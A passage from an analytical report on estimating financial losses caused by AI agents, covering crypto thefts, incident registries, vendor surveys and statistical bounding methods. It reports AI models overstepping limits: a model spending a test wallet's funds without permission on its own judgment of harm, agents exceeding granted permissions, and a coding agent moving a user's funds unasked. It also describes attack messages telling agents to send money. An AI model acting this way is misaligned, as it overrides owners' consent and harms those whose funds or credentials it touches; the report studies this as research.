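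The ledger also could not rule out a staged theft, in which an insider deliberately publishes a key and then takes the money while appearing to be a stranger. Kryll describes Owockibot's leak as an accident. An investigator testing that account would want the agent's log, which should show why it published the keys, and GitHub's records of when the file appeared and who viewed it. If the money left before the keys were public, the leak could not explain the theft.

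OpenAI's test-wallet case is almost the reverse. A model used a publicly known recovery phrase to pay fees on the Sepolia test network without permission. The reason for the payment is well documented, and the amount is close to nothing. Grigera Naón reports that OpenAI found the payment by auditing earlier model runs.

Someone who looked up the payment on Sepolia's ledger would have seen an ordinary fee from an account that anyone could use. Nothing in the entry would have linked the payment to OpenAI or to a model. The explanation for the payment comes entirely from OpenAI's logs of the model's reasoning.

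The model was right that the tokens had no cash value, which is probably also why they were still there. On a network where tokens are worth money, bots would likely have already emptied an account with a public recovery phrase. A program that mistakenly priced Sepolia's tokens as real ether could still report a substantial theft. The headline of Grigera Naón's article uses the word "robbed", which fairly describes the lack of permission but may suggest a financial loss that hardly existed. OpenAI's concern was that a model can substitute its judgment about harm for the account holder's permission. The same reasoning could do serious damage in a wallet with real money, so the case matters for safety even though it adds almost nothing to total losses.

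### Why the known losses are mostly in cryptocurrency

Losses recorded on a blockchain make up most of the known financial losses from agent incidents, partly because outsiders can find them without anyone's permission. A theft from a cryptocurrency wallet appears on a public website, whereas one from a bank account appears in the records of the customer and the banks. Security companies search the public records for thefts and publish what they find, which also advertises their services.

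Victims of cryptocurrency theft also have more reason to speak up than bank customers, who can call their bank and sometimes have a fraudulent payment reversed. Blockchain transfers normally can't be reversed, so recovery depends, as CryptoSlate points out, on the other parties, public pressure or the police. In the Grok theft, the DRB community's public effort to identify the thief may have led to the return of most of the money. Bankr also had to explain to its other users why it had suspended their transactions, so it could hardly have kept the theft from the 14 wallets secret.

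Other losses leave no comparable trace. In *Security post-mortem & suggestion*, a post on Google's developer forum, an operator describes how an agent put an API key, which gives access to a paid service, into code that visitors' browsers download. The operator recommends spending limits so that such a leak "can't bankrupt someone". Any misuse would show up only on the key owner's bill, as with the OpenAI keys in Moltbook's database. Outsiders know about the exposure because the operator chose to write about it.

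Losses from stolen data are even harder to see on a blockchain. After an agent leaks a file, a company may pay to replace credentials, hire investigators and notify its customers, but those costs appear only in its accounts. The blockchain would show a loss only if the company paid a ransom in cryptocurrency, and even then it would show only the ransom.

The ledger cases are an incomplete sample. Halborn's monthly list starts at $1 million, so it leaves out both Bankr thefts and would leave out Owockibot's. QuillAudits does include the $170,000 from the 14 wallets. It puts thefts from bridges, which move tokens between blockchains, at $28.2 million, or 54 per cent of May's losses, which implies a total of about $52 million. The two Bankr thefts had a combined gross value of about $344,000, less than 1 per cent of that total.

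This percentage is not an estimate of agents' share of all cryptocurrency theft, because ledgers don't mark which transfers an agent signed. Some of the other thefts may have involved agents without anyone noticing, and the theft from the 14 wallets may have had nothing to do with an agent's decisions. The percentage is even less useful for estimating what agents have cost people who connected them to an inbox, a company database or a credit card, most of whom may hold no cryptocurrency.

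## What do incident registries and company surveys say about realised harm?

Outsiders learn of non-cryptocurrency losses mainly through incident registries and company surveys. Registries list incidents that are already public, while in surveys companies also report incidents that nobody has published. The main registry of agent incidents contains 184 records of realised harm but no usable figures for the money lost. Surveys produce dollar figures, but nobody can match an answer to a particular event.

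### Building the Agent Incident Registry

Kumar and colleagues froze their Agent Incident Registry (AIR) for analysis on 5 September 2026. They had found 602 candidates by searching 17 kinds of source, including existing incident databases, security advisories, company disclosures, academic papers, news reports and court records. A curator used shared sources, dates and similar titles to identify candidates that described the same event, and merged 115 duplicates. That left 487 records of events disclosed since 2022.

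Each record needs at least one source that the team has retrieved and a word-for-word quotation from it. The team set aside 52 leads because it could not retrieve a source. Of the 487 records, 30 rely on secondary reports.

Kumar and colleagues acknowledge in their paper that a quotation proves only that a source made a claim, which may still be wrong. The registry's public site, Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry*, is headed "Verified agent incidents", which readers could easily take to mean that someone investigated each event.

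The curator labelled how each event became public and, separately, whether a real party suffered a consequence. The table gives the results.

| How the event became public | Records | Realised harm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the wild: someone observed a real attack or attempt | 110 | 92 | 84% |
| Safety failure: a system failed with no attacker involved | 92 | 87 | 95% |
| Responsible disclosure: someone reported a flaw in a product | 199 | 2 | 1% |
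| Research demonstration: researchers showed that an attack works | 86 | 3 | 3% |
| All records | 487 | 184 | 38% |

### Why 38 per cent is not a failure rate

The overall share of records that involve realised harm depends mostly on how many records of each kind the registry contains. Realised harm occurred in 179 of the 202 records of attacks in the wild and safety failures, but in only five of the 285 records of responsible disclosures and research demonstrations.

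If researchers had published twice as many flaws and demonstrations, and the same small fraction had harmed someone, the registry would contain 772 records, 189 of them with realised harm. The share with realised harm would fall to 24 per cent without any agent becoming safer. If researchers had published none, the share would be 89 per cent.

To estimate the risk of running an agent, you need to know how many agents were running, or how many tasks they did, and how often something went wrong. Kumar and colleagues don't have these numbers and say the registry can't provide a failure rate. The high shares for attacks in the wild and safety failures don't provide one either, because an attack is much more likely to become news if it works, and companies seldom announce that a safeguard held.

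The registry's definition of realised harm also explains part of the pattern, because it excludes demonstrations that affected nobody. Five disclosures and demonstrations did count. In one, someone used an exposed release token to publish an unauthorised version of a software package. Another counted because of more than 30,000 authentic downloads and use in companies' code repositories. That is a broad reading of harm, since a company can download something without losing anything.

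### When the agent itself acted

In 60 of the 184 records of realised harm, the agent did not take the harmful step. The AI system was the target in 29 of those 60, and a person acted on its output in the other 31.

Kumar and colleagues base their claims about agents' actions on the 336 records in which a system built on generative AI acted. Of these, 81 (24 per cent) involved realised harm. Another 44 records are about physical machines that run on other kinds of AI, and all but one of them involved realised harm. Including them would raise the share to 33 per cent.

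The share of records with realised harm, 24 per cent overall, also depends heavily on a few prolific publishers. One security-research website, embracethered.com, supplied 75 of the 336 records, none of which involved realised harm. Without that site, the share is 31 per cent. The ten largest sources supplied 170 records, 14 of them with realised harm. Without all ten, the share is 67 of 166, or 40 per cent, though Kumar and colleagues do not offer this as a corrected estimate.

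A standard confidence interval runs from 20 to 29 per cent, but it treats every record as independent. When the team resampled whole websites instead of single records, the range widened to 15 to 38 per cent. Even the wider range describes only the registry's own collection, because the team did not choose its sources at random.

In the registry, realised harm is more common in records about more autonomous agents, but most of that difference comes from how the events reached the public. Among the 336 records, the share with realised harm is 8 per cent for assistants, which respond to a user, and 54 per cent for fully autonomous agents. Flaw reports and demonstrations make up 76 of the 83 records about assistants, compared with 26 of the 59 about fully autonomous agents. In a separate check on the full catalogue, Kumar and colleagues gave each group the same mix of disclosure routes, and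 the shares became 42 per cent for assistants and 45 per cent for fully autonomous agents. Autonomy may still increase harm, but these records are not enough to show it.

### Realised harm without amounts

Kumar and colleagues left the size of losses out of their analysis for lack of data. This is the registry's most serious gap for anyone who wants to know what agents have cost. A trivial loss counts the same as a ruinous one, so the total of 184 records doesn't measure the total cost. Information on prevention is almost as poor, since the sources for 390 of the 487 records don't show whether a safeguard worked.

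One curator made or settled the initial labels, and a second person then reviewed all 487 records with those labels in view. This review can catch slips, but it doesn't show that two people working separately would agree, because people tend to accept an answer that is already in front of them. Kumar and colleagues therefore give no agreement figure. They also flagged 113 records in which it was debatable who had acted. Depending on how one settles those cases, the 33 per cent figure, which includes physical machines, could range from 27 to 42 per cent.

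The authors disclose that their employer sells agent-security products, which is a conflict of interest when they decide what to collect and how to label it. They had planned a correction process independent of the employer, but it was not running when they froze the data. They warn against using the counts as risk estimates, which is somewhat reassuring because this goes against the employer's commercial interest.

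### Cyera's 10 or 19 cases of financial harm

*Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026), a report from the data-security company Cyera, examines damage that AI systems caused without an attacker. Cyera's researchers gathered 7,246 public reports from September 2023 to May 2026, used the AI model Claude Opus 4.7 to clean and sort them, and reviewed the results by hand. They judged 344 cases relevant to businesses. In 188 of these, an autonomous AI system did harm in a company's live systems with no attacker involved.

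The page's text lists 19 cases of financial harm, but its bar chart shows 10. The two also differ on deletions (65 in the text, 69 in the chart) and hidden corruption (23 in the text, 29 in the chart). The numbers in the text add up to the stated total of 137 cases of real-world damage, while those in the chart add up to 138. This slightly favours the text, but Halamish and Tokarev don't explain the difference, so it is safest to say they found either 10 or 19 cases of financial harm.

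The main categories don't add up either. They contain 59, 22 and 137 cases, which sum to 218, but there are only 188 cases. Some may belong to more than one category.

In a longer version of the report, Halamish and Tokarev describe some of the financial cases. In three of them, an agent repeated the same steps in a loop and ran up a bill, each time of $47,000. One of these agents made 2.3 million calls to a paid service over a weekend. The report presents the bills as separate incidents, but the identical amounts suggest that they may be versions of the same story, in which case the total would be $47,000, not $141,000. Another agent cost its operator $4,200 in three hours.

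The other examples are less clear about who lost what. Some OpenClaw agents on $200-a-month subscriptions used $1,000 to $5,000 worth of computing a day. If the subscription covered this, the company that sold it bore the cost. An autonomous trading agent lost 62 per cent of its capital in 17 days, but the report doesn't give the amount or any evidence of a malfunction, and traders can lose money even when their software works properly.

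Halamish and Tokarev's discussion of access control includes a case in which a user asked Claude Code, a coding agent, to close one cryptocurrency position. The agent reportedly moved about 1,446 USDT, a token meant to be worth a dollar, from the user's ordinary wallet into their futures wallet. The user had not authorised the transfer but still owned the money, so the transfer alone was not a loss.

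The report's examples of exposed data include 3.7 million customer records from a Sears chatbot. The records were open to the public, apparently because of a misconfigured database, but the report does not say that anyone copied them. This looks more like an exposure than a harmful action by an agent.

Cyera took many of its reports from the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor, and Kumar and colleagues also searched incident databases. If a case appears in both collections, both entries may come from the same news story.

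### When a survey becomes an incident

The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how the monitor finds incidents by processing news automatically. A news service groups articles about the same event, and language models label each group as an incident, a hazard or unrelated. The models then label the individual articles, and the most common label among them becomes the group's final label. The OECD does not independently verify what the articles report.

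As a result, the monitor can record news of a survey as an incident. In May 2025 SailPoint, which sells identity-security software, published a survey on companies' use of AI agents. In it, 80 per cent of companies said their agents had taken unintended actions, and 23 per cent said someone had tricked an agent into revealing credentials. The OECD's entry *Heightened Security Risks in AI Agent Adoption* groups eight articles about this survey and related research. The model labelled four of them as incidents, two as hazards and two as background information, and the monitor classified the whole entry as an AI incident.

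Two of those articles carried the same SailPoint press release under the same headline. The model labelled one an incident because the survey reported real security failures, and the other a hazard because it found no actual harm in the article.

The monitor also has a second entry based on the survey, *AI Agents Cause Security Incidents and Raise Corporate Risk Concerns* (2025), from July. The OECD classifies this entry as a hazard because "no actual incident is described". The survey therefore added one incident and one hazard to the monitor, although it identified no event that anyone could investigate.

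Other entries are also inconsistent. The OECD's *Rubrik Research Warns of Security Gaps as Enterprise AI Agent Adoption Outpaces* classifies research by another security vendor as a hazard, which is reasonable for a forecast. But *Autonomous AI Agents Cause Data Breaches and Accelerate Cyberattacks* (2026) is listed as an incident, even though it names no victim, date or attack. The monitor is useful for finding news, but its incident count does not measure how many harmful events occurred.

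Under the AI Incident Database's stricter rule, an editor must be able to say what happened, to whom and in what setting (Atherton and McGregor, 2026, *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*). The guide excludes totals that nobody can break down into identifiable events, so the SailPoint survey would not qualify. The guide also normally excludes harmless demonstrations of security flaws, so the database should contain a smaller share of them than AIR does.

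The guide counts a near miss if someone outside the AI system prevented the harm, such as a bank employee who stopped a payment to a scammer, but usually not if the system's own safeguard prevented it. This keeps routine events out of the database, but it also excludes much of the evidence that safeguards work.

The database records allegations, and its editors do not decide whether they are true. The editors fill in the developer, the deployer and the parties harmed, but the guide lists no field for the amount lost. A tracker at MIT uses a language model to score the severity of the database's incidents in ten categories of harm. The model works from the same reports, so it can't recover a loss they leave out.

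### What companies report in surveys

Surveys suggest that agent incidents are far more common than the registries show. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a non-profit industry body, published a survey in April of 418 IT and security professionals, 65 per cent of whom said their organisation had experienced at least one incident related to AI agents in the past year. If each respondent came from a different organisation, about 272 organisations in this sample had an incident, compared with AIR's 184 records of realised harm since 2022. Most incidents probably never become public, but the respondents may also have counted minor events that no registry would accept.

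Among respondents with an incident, 61 per cent cited data exposure, 43 per cent operational disruption and 35 per cent financial loss. The Alliance's press release does not make clear that these percentages cover only organisations with incidents. The Paypers' *CSA survey finds 82% of enterprises have unknown AI agents* makes this clear, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Unchecked AI Agents Cause Cybersecurity Incidents at Two Thirds of Firms* presents the 35 per cent as a share of all organisations. If The Paypers is right, about 23 per cent of all respondents, or 95 organisations, reported a financial loss.

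Even that figure is hard to interpret. The press release gives no amounts, so the figure could include both a $500 cloud bill and a theft of millions. It also refers to "financial losses" in one place and "financial cost" in another, and the second phrase could cover the staff time that any investigation takes.

The definition of an incident is also broad. The 65 per cent figure in Token Security's *65 Percent of Enterprises Have Already Experienced AI Agent Security Incidents* (2026) refers to security incidents "involving an AI agent or autonomous workflow". An ordinary automated script might qualify as an autonomous workflow, and an agent can be involved in an incident without causing it. Infosecurity Magazine makes the stronger claim that the incidents occurred because of the use of agents.

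No respondent said that an incident had no material impact. This is surprising, because security teams handle many incidents that cause no harm. Respondents may have counted an event as an incident only if it did damage, or they may have picked the nearest effect on the list. In either case, the survey is weak evidence of how often incidents lead to harm.

Token Security, which sells security for AI agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questionnaire, although the Alliance's analysts interpreted the answers. The press release doesn't explain how the Alliance recruited respondents. People who have had trouble with agents may be more willing to answer questions about them, which would make the 65 per cent figure too high. The figure could also be too low, because 82 per cent of respondents had discovered agents they didn't know about, and respondents can't report incidents involving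 agents they haven't found.

Five days earlier, the Cloud Security Alliance had published a similar survey for a different sponsor, the agent-security company Zenity. In that survey, *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026), 47 per cent of 445 respondents reported a security incident involving an agent in the past year. The 18-percentage-point gap between the two surveys is too large to be chance if both samples were random. Incidents may have become more common between autumn 2025, when Zenity's survey took place, and January, but differences in wording or respondents could also explain the gap.

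Zenity's survey also shows how people can exaggerate a finding when they repeat it. In the survey, 53 per cent of organisations had seen agents exceed their intended permissions, and 8 per cent said this never happened. Zenity's chief executive described such violations as "routine for 9 in 10 organizations", presumably counting everyone who did not answer "never", including people who may have meant "rarely".

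Surveys by other vendors define incidents more broadly or more narrowly. Business Today's *AI Governance Gap* (2026) reports a survey by Sprinto, a compliance-software company, in which nearly a third of organisations had suffered a major AI-related security incident. DigiCert's *AI Trust Outlook* (2026) gives a figure of 78 per cent, but this includes organisations that had only identified a vulnerability. WitnessAI's *The Hidden Cost of Enterprise AI* (2026) reports that 86 per cent of respondents had investigated at least one AI-related security or operational incident. An operational incident might be a service failure with no attacker, and it need not involve an agent.

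| Survey | What respondents reported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Sprinto, in Business Today | A major AI-related security incident | Nearly a third |
| Cloud Security Alliance, for Zenity | A security incident involving an AI agent | 47% |
| Cloud Security Alliance, for Token Security | An incident involving an AI agent or autonomous workflow | 65% |
| DigiCert | An AI-related security incident or a vulnerability | 78% |
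| WitnessAI | An investigation of an AI-related security or operational incident | 86% |

### The million-dollar incidents

WitnessAI's survey is unusual because it includes dollar amounts. The Harris Poll questioned 300 senior executives at US organisations with at least 1,000 employees between 11 May and 1 June 2026. Of these, 21 per cent (about 63 people) put the cost of their most significant AI incident in the past year at $1 million or more. Twelve per cent said $1 million to $4.9 million, 7 per cent said $5 million to $14.9 million, and 2 per cent said more.

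These costs include legal fees, repairs, fines and the lost value of intellectual property. A company can add up its legal bills, but it must largely rely on judgement to value a leaked design, and that estimate could easily push the cost of an incident past $1 million. Respondents also gave approximate figures. Only 46 per cent said their chief financial officer actively modelled AI-specific risks and returns, so many of the estimates may not have come from company accounts.

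The most senior respondents reported larger losses. Among chief executives and other top officers, 28 per cent put the loss from their worst incident at $1 million or more, compared with 18 per cent of vice-presidents. Top officers may know about legal settlements that vice-presidents never see, or they may know less about what happened and guess too high. WitnessAI does not say whether the two groups worked at the same companies, so they may also have been describing different incidents.

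WitnessAI also reports that the total cost of AI incidents over the year was $2 million or more for 43 per cent. It describes this in one place as a share of everyone surveyed and in another as a share of those who had incidents, which would make it about 37 per cent of everyone. Even with the lower figure, at least 16 per cent of all respondents had total costs of $2 million or more without any single incident reaching $1 million, so each of their companies must have had at least three costly incidents in the year. This is possible at a large company, but respondents may also have been guessing at the totals.

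The press report *AI security incidents cost large firms millions, study finds* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes the 21 per cent as the cost of security incidents, although the survey question also covered operational ones. It quotes WitnessAI's chief executive, who links the costs to "agentic AI", meaning AI agents, but the survey did not separate agents from other AI. WitnessAI sells software for monitoring AI use, including agents.

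The report also lists estimates of possible costs beside the costs of actual incidents. For example, 36 per cent of respondents estimated that regulatory penalties could put 3 to 5 per cent of their annual revenue at risk if unmanaged AI, such as a rogue agent, exposed sensitive data. WitnessAI concludes that AI risk "now shows up on the balance sheet", but these estimates are not realised losses, because they concern leaks that have not happened and penalties that no regulator has imposed.

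Neither the Alliance's press release nor WitnessAI's report mentions checking any answer against a log, an invoice or an insurance claim. Surveys rarely make such checks, and some executives may answer only because they are anonymous. But the largest claims have the least support, because only about six people put their worst incident at $15 million or more, and WitnessAI does not name their companies or describe what happened.

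## How can a loss nobody has measured be bounded?

Even without logs or invoices, an outsider can estimate what an attack may have cost by working through the steps between the attack and the loss. For a campaign that tells agents to send money, the expected loss is the product of four factors:

*L = N × a × f × m*

Here *N* is the number of operators whose agents read the attack, *a* is the share of those agents that act on it, *f* is the share of the agents acting on it that can reach funds, and *m* is the mean amount sent by each agent in that last group. Measuring *f* among all operators would overstate the loss if people who connect a wallet also choose agents that are harder to trick.

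### A worked range

The table uses invented numbers for a campaign on a forum for agents.

| Factor | Low | High | High ÷ low | How an outsider could narrow it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operators reached | 10,000 | 100,000 | 10 | Post a harmless link in the same place and count visits |
| Share whose agent acts | 0.1% | 5% | 50 | Show the message to test agents |
| Share with funds within reach | 1% | 10% | 10 | Ask a random sample of operators |
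| Mean amount taken | $50 | $500 | 10 | Read the sum the message demands |
| Expected loss | $5 | $250,000 | 50,000 | |

At the low end, ten agents act on the message, and each has a 1 per cent chance of having access to funds. The $5 estimate therefore represents roughly a one-in-ten chance that somebody loses $50. At the high end, 5,000 agents act on the message and 500 operators lose $500 each.

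The true figure is unlikely to be near either end, because all four factors would have to be extreme in the same direction. Suppose the factors are independent and each is spread evenly in terms of ratios, so that 10,000 to 20,000 operators is as likely as 50,000 to 100,000. Then there is a 90% chance that the expected loss is between about $80 and $16,000. This range is much more useful, but it is narrower only because of the assumptions. The factors may well not be independent, since a convincing post could collect more votes, reach more agents and persuade a larger share of them.

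The share of agents that act, *a*, is the most uncertain factor, so measuring it would help most. A researcher could show the message to 300 test agents with empty wallets. If 1 per cent or more of agents obeyed such messages, there would be at most a 5 per cent chance that none of the 300 did. If none obeyed, the researcher could reasonably lower the ceiling for *a* from 5 to 1 per cent, which would cut the top of the range from $250,000 to $50,000. But the test agents would have to resemble the real ones in model, settings and permissions, and testing 300 copies of one agent would reveal little about the others.

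The share of agents with access to funds is harder for outsiders to measure, because only operators know what they have connected to their agents. If the attacker collected the money at one known address on a public ledger, the total received there can sometimes replace the whole calculation.

### Why no reported loss doesn't mean no loss

Suppose *k* operators have lost money, and each loss becomes public with probability *d*, independently of the others. The chance that all of them stay hidden is (1 − *d*)^*k*. If *d* is 5 per cent, 58 losses all stay hidden about 5 per cent of the time, so someone who finds no reported losses can't rule out as many as 58 real ones at the usual 5 per cent significance level. That limit is 13 if *d* is 20 per cent, and 298 if *d* is 1 per cent.

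Researchers can seldom measure *d*, because they would need to know about the hidden cases. One exception is Hive, a criminal group that locked organisations' files and demanded ransoms. The FBI's director estimated that only 20 per cent of Hive's victims had reported to law enforcement, according to Axios' *FBI wants more ransomware victims to report attacks* (2023). The FBI could estimate this because its agents had had access to Hive's control panel for seven months and could identify victims there, according to The Record's *We hacked the hackers*.

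The share of agent losses that become public may well be lower than 20 per cent, because an operator whose agent sends a stranger $50 may never notice, whereas a ransomware victim knows about the attack at once. Hive's victims also only had to tell the police, not the public, to count as having reported.

The bound also depends heavily on the assumption of independence. If all 58 losses happened on one platform, and the platform had a 5 per cent chance of disclosing them all together, they would stay hidden 95 per cent of the time, and a lack of disclosures would be almost no evidence that there had been no losses.

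A lack of reported losses soon after an attack is also weaker evidence that none occurred than a lack of reports years later. *Bayesian Nowcasting Data Breach IBNR Incidents* (2024) notes that companies may discover a data breach months or even years after it occurred. Insurers call such losses "incurred but not reported" and set money aside for them rather than assume that a year with no reported losses had none.

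The same problem affects research on company filings. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) matched AI incidents to the risks that companies had disclosed to the US securities regulator. When a company had not disclosed the relevant risk, the study could not determine whether the incident had cost nothing or had caused a loss that the company did not disclose.

### Estimating hidden incidents from two lists

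Capture–recapture estimates how many cases are missing from every list. Biologists use it to count animals, as *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) explains. They catch and tag some animals, release them, and later catch another group. If 40 per cent of the later group have tags, the biologists probably tagged about 40 per cent of the whole population.

Now suppose Anna lists 40 thefts from agents' operators, Ben lists 30, and 12 thefts appear on both lists. Anna has found 12 of Ben's 30, or 40 per cent. If she has also found 40 per cent of all thefts, the total is 40 ÷ 0.4, or 100. The usual formula, 40 × 30 / 12, gives the same answer. Together they have found 58 different thefts, so about 42 are missing from both lists.

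This works only if being on Anna's list makes a theft neither more nor less likely to be on Ben's. *Doubly robust capture-recapture methods for estimating population size* (2021) traces this assumption to Petersen's version of the method from 1896. The assumption fails if Anna and Ben read the same newspapers. A widely reported theft will then probably be on both lists and an obscure one on neither, so the overlap will be too large and the estimate too low. If both lists contained the same 40 thefts, the formula would give a total of 40, implying that no thefts were missing. But *drpop* (2021) notes that two identical lists contain no more information about the missing cases than one.

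*Partial identification and dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys* (Sun, Van Baelen and colleagues, 2020) shows how to replace the assumption that the lists are independent with a range for how dependent they are. Dependence is measured by an odds ratio, which is the odds that a theft is on Ben's list if it is on Anna's, divided by the odds if it isn't. A ratio of 1 means that the lists are independent. Here, 12 thefts are on both lists, 28 only on Anna's and 18 only on Ben's, so the estimated number of hidden thefts is 28 × 18 / 12 = 42, multiplied by the odds ratio. If the ratio could be anything from 1 to 5, the estimated total is between 100 and 268.

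The ratio can't be calculated from the lists alone, so the researcher has to justify its limits from knowledge of how each list was compiled. That would be difficult for the two largest public collections of AI incidents. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* concludes that the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor probably draw on substantially overlapping news sources. Kumar and colleagues likewise warn that the duplicates in their registry's sources can't be used to work out how many events nobody disclosed or found.

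Matching errors can also distort the estimate. If Anna and Ben describe three of the 12 shared thefts so differently that nobody recognises them as the same events, the overlap falls to nine and the estimate rises to 133.

More seriously, some losses may have no chance of appearing on any list. If another 1,000 operators were robbed and never noticed, both lists and their overlap would be the same, and the formula would still give 100. More data from the same sources would not correct this.

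In *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation*, Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield (2021) argue that every capture–recapture estimate needs an assumption about how the unseen cases relate to the seen ones, and that this assumption can't be tested with the data. Different assumptions can fit the observed lists equally well yet give very different totals. They recommend publishing no estimate if researchers can't justify an assumption for the data they have. This seems right, and it probably applies to agent losses today.

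The method can produce a wide range of estimates even where researchers have long-running records. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) applied an extended version of it to records from the International Organization for Migration and estimated that between 6,210 and 15,701 deaths were missing from those records. The paper cautions that other ways of collecting the data might have produced substantially different estimates.

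### How one answer becomes $10 billion

Researchers can estimate losses without public reports by asking a sample of people what they lost and scaling up the answers. Florêncio and Herley (2016) argue in *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* that cybercrime totals produced this way should not be trusted at all.

In a survey of 1,000 people from a population of 200 million, each respondent represents 200,000 people. If one person falsely claims to have lost $50,000, the estimated total rises by $10 billion ($50,000 × 200,000). Other people's understatements are unlikely to cancel this out, because people can exaggerate a loss without limit but cannot report one below zero.

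Something similar almost happened in a 2006 survey of identity theft by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The FTC discarded two of about 5,000 answers because one did not describe identity theft and the other was inconsistent with the record. Including them would have added $37.3 billion, roughly tripling the total.

False answers distort a survey more when the crime is rare. If 1 per cent of people have lost money and another 1 per cent habitually make things up, up to half of the reported losses could be invented. Florêncio and Herley also show that if victims are five times as likely as other people to answer the survey, the estimated share of victims will be about five times too high.

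Their claim that the bias is always upward is too strong. Exaggerated answers do raise the estimate, but a survey can also miss the largest real losses. Suppose one company in 10,000 loses $10 million because of an agent. The average loss is then $1,000 per company, but a random survey of 300 companies has a 97 per cent chance of including none of the victims. Most such surveys would therefore give too low a total, and the few that included a victim would give one that was far too high.

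Statisticians call a distribution heavy-tailed if a few very large cases can make up much of the total. Florêncio and Herley suggest checking for this by dividing the mean loss by the median, the loss of the person in the middle. The ratio for household wealth in the United States is about 4, and they argue that an ordinary survey can't give a reliable estimate when the ratio is higher than that.

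Fraud losses can be far more concentrated than that. Americans aged 60 and over reported losing about $3 billion to fraud in 2025, according to IBTimes UK's *Older Americans Report $3B Lost to Fraud in 2025*. The 6,769 reports of losses of $100,000 or more were 6 per cent of those involving a loss, but made up 70 per cent of the money. These figures imply a mean loss of about $27,000, roughly 30 times the median of about $900 given in Foster's *The FTC told Congress*.

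These complaints come from people and cover all kinds of fraud, so losses from agents may follow a different pattern. But loss totals estimated from surveys about AI incidents also depend heavily on a few answers. If someone scaled WitnessAI's survey of 300 executives up to 10,000 companies, each answer of $15 million or more would add at least $500 million to the total.

### What insurance claims leave out

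Other research starts from records of individual incidents. *Entity-Specific Cyber Risk Assessment using InsurTech Empowered Risk Factors* (2025) describes several examples, including a 2019 study by Eling and Wirfs that extracted cyber incidents from a database of companies' operational losses. These records improve on surveys because each amount belongs to a specific event, but losses from unrecorded events are still missing.

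Insurance claims are especially useful because an insurer has a reason to check a loss before paying for it. Florêncio and Herley report that in 2010 an executive at the insurer Chubb said the industry had "no financial impact data" on cyber incidents. Claims data have improved since then but still omit a lot.

An insurance customer bears a loss up to the deductible, and the insurer pays the rest up to the policy's limit. Suppose the deductible is $10,000 and the limit is $1 million. A customer who loses $3,000 receives nothing and has little reason to file a claim. A customer who loses $5 million receives $1 million, and so does one who loses $50 million, so a researcher who sees only the payments can't tell the two losses apart. Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026) call this "clipping" in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*. They add that unsettled claims may contain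 only estimates or placeholder amounts.

Henderson and colleagues measured the size of an event by its number of victims. They used a language model to sort cyber insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 and found more than 150 events that affected at least two organisations. Four of the events were already known to have caused very large economic losses, and all four ranked among the ten with the most victims, after adjusting for the number of claims each year. The number of victims is thus a reasonable guide to which events caused the largest losses, though they expect that events with equal numbers of victims can differ tenfold in cost.

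They found that a tenfold increase in an event's size made it five to seven times less likely. If that pattern continues, each tenfold size band contributes about 1.4 to 2 times as much to the total cost as the band below it. Much of the long-run cost would then come from events too rare to appear in five years of claims. They extrapolate to an event 100 times larger than the biggest in the data, a long way to extend a pattern they call only statistically plausible.

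Claims can also mislead in the opposite direction. *Severity estimation in dependent collective risk models* (2026) considers the case where customers who claim more often also make larger claims. Those customers supply a disproportionate share of the data, so an analyst who pools all the claims will overestimate how common very large losses are.

Insurance data would be most useful for large losses at companies that buy cyber cover. They would reveal little about a hobbyist who loses $200 from an agent's wallet, because the hobbyist probably has no policy and the loss would be below the deductible anyway. Henderson and colleagues' claims data also end in 2024, before the agent incidents of 2026.

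Researchers sometimes fill in missing amounts from other records. *Estimating the Social Cost of Corporate Data Breaches* (2026) recovered the sizes of 1,358 breaches from US health department data. It also used 803 breaches with both state and national figures to estimate national totals for breaches that had only state figures. Where two sources disagreed about a breach, it kept the higher number, which is sensible for a maximum but not for a best estimate. Nobody could do the same for agent incidents yet, because too few have a known loss from which to estimate the others.

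### Bounds that assume nothing about the missing cases

A more cautious method starts by calculating the result if every missing case were as good as possible, and again if every one were as bad as possible. *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate* (Manski and Molinari, 2020) applied it to Illinois, which had tested about 0.5 per cent of its population by 6 April 2020. If nothing was known about the untested people, anywhere from none to all of them could have been infected, so the possible infection rate spanned more than 99 percentage points.

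Manski and Molinari then also assumed that untested people were no more likely to be infected than tested people, which was easy to defend because Illinois mostly tested people with symptoms or close contact with a known case. They allowed for 10 to 40 per cent of negative results being wrong. The range narrowed to between 0.1 and 51.7 per cent, which is still wide, but a reader can see exactly which assumptions produced it. Manski and Molinari observe that it is easy to find a credible lower bound but difficult to find an upper bound that is both credible and informative.

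The same approach works for agents. Suppose a platform has 10,000 operators, 200 of them let an auditor check their accounts, and the auditor finds that four of those 200 lost money. With no assumption about the other 9,800, the number of operators that lost money is between four and 9,804. If the unaudited operators are no more likely to have lost money than the audited ones, the maximum falls to 2 per cent of 10,000, or 200.

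Whether that assumption is reasonable depends on why operators agreed to the audit. If they suspected a theft, the assumption is probably reasonable. But if the most careful operators volunteered, the others may have lost money more often, and 200 would no longer be a maximum.

Knowing the maximum number of victims isn't enough to bound the total loss, because a single operator could have lost a large amount. If the platform capped each agent's total spending at $500, 200 victims could have lost at most $100,000, and 9,804 victims about $4.9 million. Spending caps therefore help outsiders bound a loss, in addition to helping operators prevent one.

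### Range, lower bound or no figure

A lower bound is appropriate when someone has verified some losses but others may be missing. For the theft from Bankr users' wallets, a reporter could add up the transfers that the owners confirmed as thefts, counting each one once, and write "at least" before the total. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* suggests that even a database that overcounts some incidents probably gives a reasonable lower bound for most forms of harm, because so many harms go unreported. That may be true of AI incidents in general, but it isn't a safe assumption for money lost through agents. Many entries in these databases describe no loss, and unreported losses elsewhere don't make it correct to count those entries as losses.

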